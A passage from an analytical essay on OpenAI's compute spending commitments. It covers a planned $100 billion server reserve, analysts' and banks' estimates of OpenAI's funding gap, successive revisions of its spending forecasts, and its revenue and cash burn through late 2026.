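Few analysts seem to have reacted to the reserve itself, and press summaries mostly repeated its figures. Three days after The Information's article, Shih (2025) reviewed the week's news in *WSS* for the data-centre research firm Structure Research and discussed the Oracle contract but not the reserve. He thought it was fair to ask whether Oracle could build so much by 2027 and whether OpenAI would grow fast enough to need it, but he took the deals as a clear sign of demand. Nvidia's investment plan, announced days after the article, probably drew attention away from the reserve.

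Shortly before the reserve became public, Amir Efrati wrote in The Information that a handful of AI developers now supported much of the technology market's value, which he found perhaps a little scary. Oracle's shares had just risen 35% in a day because of its new contracts. He argued that OpenAI could sign such contracts because large investors were willing to cover its losses.

### Could OpenAI pay for what it had promised?

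Analysts said much more about OpenAI's overall spending than about the reserve servers. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson thought the company had enough capital for a while but not for everything it had promised. Most of the bills fall due late in the decade, so OpenAI could meet its early payments and still run short later.

Citi estimated that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $50 billion to build. The reserve's budget would rent roughly 1.5 gigawatts, which would cost providers about $75 billion at that price. Five years of rent would bring them $100 billion, leaving $25 billion for electricity, interest and profit. That is a small amount unless they can keep renting out the servers afterwards, so they would probably want a longer contract.

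*OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarises a fuller model that HSBC built in November 2025. The bank had just added OpenAI's new cloud contracts, including $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. It estimated that cloud and AI infrastructure would cost OpenAI $792 billion from late 2025 through 2030. For revenue, the bank assumed that 44% of the world's adults would use OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10% in 2025, that a larger share of users would pay, and that AI companies would win part of the digital advertising market. On these assumptions, OpenAI's revenue would be just over $213 billion in 2030. The company would still have spent more cash than it took in, and would need to find another $207 billion.

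HSBC's revenue forecast for 2030 is slightly higher than the $200 billion OpenAI itself had forecast two months earlier, so the gap comes mainly from the cost of the contracts. Lichtenberg also mentions a data-centre rental bill of $620 billion but gives no period for it, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's own $450 billion.

HSBC considered several ways to close the gap. If 20% of users paid instead of 10%, revenue could rise by $194 billion. That looks like nearly enough, but some of the money would go on serving the new subscribers. OpenAI could also sell more advertising, use its servers more efficiently or withdraw from some of its data-centre commitments. HSBC thought borrowing might be the hardest option, because heavy borrowing by Oracle and Meta had already made lenders nervous. The reserve would have been one of the easiest things to give up if it was still only a projection at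 that point.

### The case for the spending

Optimists relied largely on strong demand to justify the spending, and in April 2026 they had to defend that argument. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026, and that Friar had warned colleagues the company might struggle to fund future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous", but shares in Oracle, CoreWeave and several chipmakers fell. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush considered this an overreaction and said his firm would be buying Oracle. Wedbush's analysts saw very strong demand from consumers and businesses.

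Revenue over the next two quarters supported Wedbush's view. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI now expects $35 billion for 2026, about 16% more than it previously forecast (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*). But steep price cuts helped produce this growth, so its servers' workload has presumably grown faster than its revenue.

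Investors and suppliers have also been willing to pay. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion, almost three fifths of HSBC's gap, although HSBC may already have counted some of that money. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) explains that partners finance much of the construction, which keeps the upfront cost out of OpenAI's cash flow. The partners must raise this money themselves. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and new shares, and CoreWeave relies on debt, prepayments and share sales, according to 鲍 and 张. This arrangement works only as long as the partners' lenders expect OpenAI to pay its rent.

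The last part of the favourable case is that the contracts may bend. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, lists the biggest ones, using an analysis by Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein:

- Oracle, about $300 billion
- Microsoft, about $250 billion
- Amazon, about $138 billion
- CoreWeave, up to $22.4 billion

OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon mostly run for five to eight years. Providers deliver the capacity in stages, and OpenAI starts paying for each stage when it opens, so delays and cancelled projects would reduce or postpone the bill. The CoreWeave figure is a maximum, and CoreWeave has no guaranteed minimum revenue. 鲍 and 张 report that OpenAI has given no timetable for the Microsoft spending and that most of the six gigawatts it has contracted from Oracle are still in development.

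It is much less clear how easily OpenAI could cancel its contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an article from a small contract tracker, counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts at face value, most of them with no disclosed cancellation terms. It marks $441.7 billion as non-cancelable for Anthropic, which had to publish its terms before selling shares. OpenAI's contracts could be looser or just as strict, but Anthropic's filing is a reason to doubt that suppliers routinely let large AI customers cancel.

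Moerdler saw little near-term contract risk for the large cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He worried more about companies that mainly rent out computing power, because they depend on expensive financing and on customers continuing to lease. These companies could suffer if the shortage eased. Reports of unsold servers appeared a few weeks later.

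### How the forecasts moved

OpenAI's own spending forecasts changed several times after the reserve became public. In late 2025 Altman laid out a plan for $1.4 trillion of compute over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). The same month, The Information reported a forecast of $665 billion for running and training its AI. In July the compute projection rose to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal included an even larger figure, which the Financial Times published in September.

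| Date of figure | Amount | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $450 billion | 2025–2030 | Projected server rentals, including the $100 billion reserve | Kachwala and Bajwa |
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Altman's total for compute | Lichtenberg |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | By 2030 | Projected compute | Ghaffary |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | Through 2030 | Projected cost of running and training AI | The Information |
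| July 2026 | $750 billion | By 2030 | Projected compute | Hess |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Projected compute and infrastructure | Stan |
| November 2026 | $614 billion | Through 2030 | Bernstein's estimate of spending under disclosed contracts | 杨 |

Most of the differences between rows mean very little. OpenAI's $600 billion figure is 57% lower than its $1.4 trillion figure, but it runs only to 2030, while the larger one covers eight years. HSBC estimated infrastructure costs of $792 billion before the end of 2030, and $600 billion is only about 24% below that. Even this comparison is imperfect because it sets a company's plan against a bank's estimate.

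The $665 billion is spending, although at least one summary calls it cash burn. Revenue will pay for much of it. The same forecasts added $111 billion to OpenAI's expected burn through 2030, which The Information says more than doubled the earlier figure. The new total must therefore be less than $222 billion, which is about a third of the spending.

Bernstein's figure differs from the others because the firm starts from contracts and assumes that all of them run on schedule. Moerdler expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, and adding that year to his $614 billion gives $798 billion. The four contracts listed above total only about $710 billion, so he must be counting other agreements or assuming that some continue past their present value. Forecasts ending in 2030 stop just before the year he expects to be the most expensive.

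The rise from $600 billion to $750 billion is the easiest to interpret, since Hess describes it as a revision of the same projection. OpenAI planned to spend 25% more than it had planned five months earlier. The $856 billion figure may not be a further increase, since Stan warns that "infrastructure" may cover things the February compute figure left out.

HSBC's cost estimate has held up fairly well, as OpenAI's July presentation gave a figure within about 8% of it for nearly the same period. Their revenue forecasts differed much more, with the presentation projecting $350 billion in 2030.

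### The reserve in later forecasts

Neither the published accounts of these later forecasts nor the lists of OpenAI's contracts show the reserve separately, and what happened to it is unknown. OpenAI may have signed contracts for the capacity and stopped calling it a reserve, or dropped the idea when it revised its plans. Everyday demand may also have grown enough to use up the planned capacity before OpenAI rented any of it as a reserve.

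Some gaps between figures in the table are about the size of the reserve, but that is poor evidence that the reserve explains them. The two July 2026 figures differ by $106 billion, but the nearly $100 billion meant for OpenAI's own data centres and chips would fit the word "infrastructure" better than the reserve would. The $750 billion projection exceeds Bernstein's estimate by $136 billion, which could include a reserve that OpenAI has not yet contracted. The difference could equally come from contracts that OpenAI has not disclosed, or from Moerdler's guesses about when data centres will open.

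### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

The July presentation projected negative free cash flow, essentially cash burn, of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. Stan notes that this was an improvement on the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May. But the yearly forecasts from September 2025 add up to a burn of only $69 billion over the same five years. The expected burn had quadrupled, even though OpenAI had raised its 2030 revenue forecast by about 75%.

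The near-term forecasts have since worsened. OpenAI is on track to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. If the five-year total of $278 billion still holds, the burn from 2028 through 2030 would average about $64 billion a year.

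OpenAI's revenue for 2026 looks likely to be about $5 billion higher than it forecast in September 2025, and its cash burn $28 billion higher, which implies about $33 billion of extra spending. So far, this fits badly with the executives' claim that extra servers would pay for themselves. But servers explain only part of the spending. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to computing contracts and hardware development, and OpenAI is also paying to develop its own chip and a consumer device.

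OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell to $1.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, from about $1.50 in the second. Dina reports that documents The Wall Street Journal saw showed a third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of employee stock compensation, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, but stock compensation uses no cash, so this figure doesn't measure the quarter's cash burn.

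OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected. The report's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI replied that its advertising was growing rapidly and that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

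Annualized revenue is a loose measure that projects a full year's sales from a short period. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, explains that a figure of $70 billion had circulated in September because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. When the lower figure of nearly $50 billion came out on 8 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6%.

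Revenue at a steady annual rate of $50 billion would total $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the nearly $13 billion OpenAI expected. Its 2027 forecast of about $105 billion would be much harder to meet. If annualized revenue started that year at $50 billion and rose in a straight line, it would have to reach $160 billion by the end.

OpenAI has time to recover. It held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, 杨 reports, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Either amount should cover the cash burn forecast for 2027, consistent with Luria's view that the company had enough for a while. But both are far below $278 billion, so OpenAI will need more capital or much better results before 2030. In early December, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and valuation it sought. It plans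 to go public in 2027.
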